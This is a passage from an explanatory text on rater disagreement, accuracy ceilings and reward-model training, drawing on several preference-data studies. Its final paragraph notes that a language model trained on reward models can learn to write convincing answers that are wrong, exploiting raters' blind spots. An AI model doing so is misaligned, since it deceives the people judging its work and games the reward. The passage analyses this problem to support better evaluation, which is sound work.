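Disagreement between people can also be too small to explain a model's errors. For *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated images that pairs of classifiers put in different categories, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. People agreed with each other 81.3% of the time, so the highest agreement a model could reach with them is between 81.3% and 89.6%. Seventeen other classifiers, all trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to images, agreed with people 67.3% of the time. At least 14 percentage points of the shortfall therefore come from the classifiers. The images were chosen to be difficult for such models,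 so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs.

### From similarity to preference

In a preference comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and chooses the better one. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices by giving each response a score. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high scores, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

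Reward models usually turn scores into choice probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula. In the version used in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the probability that a rater prefers response *A* to response *B* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A-r_B)/\beta}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and β sets how noisy the choices are. As in the ranking models, a difference in scores replaces STE's difference in squared distances. If 14 of 20 raters prefer *A*, the log loss is lowest when the scores differ by β ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85β. The ceiling on accuracy carries over as well, because it depends only on the choice probabilities.

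But a reward model puts all the responses to a prompt on one scale of quality, while a similarity map can have many dimensions. Someone who wants short answers and someone who wants detailed ones may rank the same responses in opposite orders, and one scale cannot represent both rankings.

A similarity map that follows the majority misplaces some objects for the minority, whereas a language model trained on the majority's preferences can give everyone the response the majority likes. If 60% of people prefer long answers and 40% prefer short ones, the model may give everyone long answers.

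### Rater agreement and reward-model accuracy on the same data

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked professional designers to compare images that four AI models had produced from the same brief. Five designers judged each pair on one of nine criteria, such as typography or colour harmony. They were unanimous on 17.3% of the pairs, split 4–1 on 36.1% and split 3–2 on 46.6%. Two designers match in 60% of cases when the panel splits 4–1 and in 40% when it splits 3–2, so pairwise agreement is

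$$0.173 + 0.6 \times 0.361 + 0.4 \times 0.466 \approx 57.6\%$$

The agreement bounds then place the maximum accuracy for predicting one designer's answer between 57.6% and 69.5%. Using the full counts, as with the wood samples, narrows this range to 63–69%.

Zhu and colleagues give a ceiling of 74.1%, which is too high for this target. They describe it as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four, but it is the average share of the five designers who chose the more popular answer. That share would average 68.8% even if all five answered by coin toss. Comparing one designer with the majority of the other four gives only 60.2%, because in a 3–2 split the other four are tied if the designer is on the larger side and outvote the designer otherwise.

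A small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%. How good this is depends on the target.

| Target | Ceiling | Share of the distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One designer's answer | 63–69% | 60–83% |
| Majority of the five designers | 70–81% | 36–55% |
| Ceiling that Zhu and colleagues used | 74.1% | 46% |

They describe the network as predicting the panel's majority, so the second row seems the right one to use, and it leaves at least nine points of room for improvement. Nine existing systems matched the majority on only 49.9% to 54.3% of pairs. The best of them had learned from over 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images, so a large amount of preference data did not make up for the difference in the kind of image.

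*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning by language models, has a similar problem with its ceiling. Annotators chose among three possible answers and agreed with each other 71.7% of the time, while the model agreed with them 60.3% of the time. The paper's ceiling of 83.9% assumes that annotators are equally reliable on every question and that their errors are spread evenly over the other two answers. These assumptions give the highest ceiling possible for three options at that rate of agreement between annotators, so the true ceiling could be anywhere from 71.7% to 83.9%.

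The paper checks the assumption by noting that it correctly predicts how often all three annotators agree, about 59% of the time. However, the same figure could come from a mixture of questions on which everyone agrees and questions that split people evenly between two or three answers, and the accuracy ceiling would then be only 71.7%.

### Ways to train on divided answers

A developer can train the reward model on only the majority answer to each comparison or on all the answers. With log loss, training on every answer separately is equivalent to using each option's share of the answers as a soft label. Using only the majority answer turns a 14–6 split into 20–0, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart.

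Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared these options in *Diverging Preferences*, using two collections of language-model responses, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. When raters agreed on a MultiPref pair, a model trained on majority labels gave the response they preferred an average probability of 79%, compared with 67% for a model trained on all the answers. Neither model could tell divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed.

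A 50% probability that a rater prefers one response to another can come from a near-tie or from two camps with strong, opposite preferences. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave each response a mean score and a spread. They counted a difference in scores below 0.5 as a tie and one of at least 1.5 as a strong preference. If the mean difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, about 68% of raters should call it a tie and almost none should have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call it a tie and 45% should strongly prefer one of the responses. Training on the strength of preferences lets the model learn which case applies, which would be impossible with two-option answers.

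The table shows how often each model predicted a rater's choice and how well it identified strongly divisive pairs. The second score is the probability that the model ranks a random strongly divisive pair as more divisive than a random pair from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Training method | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, finding divisive pairs | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, finding divisive pairs |
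|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| All answers | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Distribution of 1–5 ratings | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Each test used 500 pairs, so the small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. Modelling the spread improved detection of divisive pairs without clearly reducing accuracy, but detection is still far from reliable.

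None of these models predicts which raters will prefer which response. To predict this, a developer needs a model with parameters for each rater or group, and some earlier answers from the person the model is serving. In Higashi's experiment with faces, using 20 answers from each person raised accuracy by about six points. Zhang and colleagues did not test this approach on language-model responses.

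As with triplets, more repeats are mainly worth paying for in the test set, because new comparisons usually help training more.

Another option is to recruit raters who know the subject. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used raters with relevant degrees for science questions and raters with software experience for programming questions. They report a weighted kappa of about 0.89, a measure of agreement that subtracts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when raters agree perfectly. The figure was almost the same for specialist and general questions.

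It says little about the raters, however, because Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three answers to each question that agreed most. Any five answers to a two-option question include at least three that match, so this rule would produce perfect agreement even from coin tosses. Their scale had six levels of preference, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. For the earlier HelpSteer2 data, kappa was 0.878 after similar filtering, while Zhang and colleagues found 0.389 without it. (They calculated preferences from separate helpfulness ratings, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.)

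Experts still disagree about taste, and the designers in *TASTE* often split 3–2. They agreed most on whether an image contained the requested text, correctly spelled, and least on colour harmony. Asking raters about something they can check may therefore increase agreement more than hiring experts.

### Error to remove or difference to represent

Wang and colleagues also dropped a comparison if the three closest answers still differed by more than two levels, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that some raters had missed something important. The case for removing disagreement is strongest when one response is wrong. A rater who overlooks a bug has made a mistake rather than expressed a value, and a reward model that reproduced such raters' judgments would give buggy code partial credit. Reward models trained on the filtered data scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a test covering chat,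 safety, mathematics and code, about ten points better than earlier models. The dataset was also larger and more specialised than its predecessor, so the filtering may explain only part of the improvement.

Researchers who test reward models against noisy data also often assume that each comparison has a true label and that any departure from it is an error. For example, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates raters who misjudge the strength of a preference by one level and raters who answer at random.

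The case for representing disagreement is strongest when both responses are acceptable. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and it wouldn't be a mistake to prefer the 53-word response to the 356-word one. The researchers read samples of divisive pairs and found that length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%, respectively. Some pairs had more than one cause of disagreement. The researchers attribute over 75% of disagreements to individual preferences or unclear prompts.

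Ignoring disagreement between raters can also distort tests of AI systems. Developers often use a language model to judge which of two responses is better. Zhang and colleagues found that their judge chose a winner for 74% of the divisive MultiPref pairs, about as often as when raters agreed. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%, so a model could lose points for a refusal that many raters preferred.

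Zhu and colleagues argue that the designers in their study shared a weak common order, with individual noise around it. Their evidence is that majority preferences seldom formed cycles, in which *A* beats *B*, *B* beats *C* and *C* beats *A*. Two camps with opposite orders could also produce this result. If three designers share one order and two share the reverse, the majority always follows the larger camp and no cycle appears, so the test could only detect more complicated divisions.

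For everyday requests to language models, the evidence suggests that raters disagree mainly because their preferences differ, not because they make mistakes. Most of these differences concern length, format and taste, and fewer involve moral values. However, the researchers inferred the reasons from the responses, and a rater who chose the longer answer may simply have been careless. Asking the same raters again, after pointing out any factual errors, would help to separate the causes. Until then, it makes sense to correct disagreements about checkable facts and, for the rest, to keep a record of the share of raters who chose each answer.

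### Agreement with raters and competence at the task

As in the lie-detection example, the ceiling applies to predicting people's answers, not to doing the task itself. Suppose 70% of raters think the first of two proofs is valid, when only the second is. A system that correctly picks the second proof agrees with 30% of the raters. To reach the highest possible agreement, 70%, it would have to pick the wrong proof.

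If all the raters make the same mistake, the ceiling on prediction accuracy is 100%, but only a system that also makes that mistake can reach it. Raters can agree because they share misconceptions, have similar backgrounds, or were all instructed to look for the same thing. High agreement therefore shows that their answers are predictable, but it doesn't show that they are right.

*Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) makes a related point about judgments of how safe streets look. Its ceiling limits how closely a model can agree with the people in the study, not with an ideal observer, and the two can differ because a street that looks safe to everyone may still be dangerous.

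A reward model can predict raters' choices almost as accurately as their disagreement allows and still reward answers with mistakes that raters fail to notice. A language model trained on those rewards can learn to write convincing answers that are wrong. Catching such answers requires evidence from outside the comparisons, such as the result of running the code or checking the proof.
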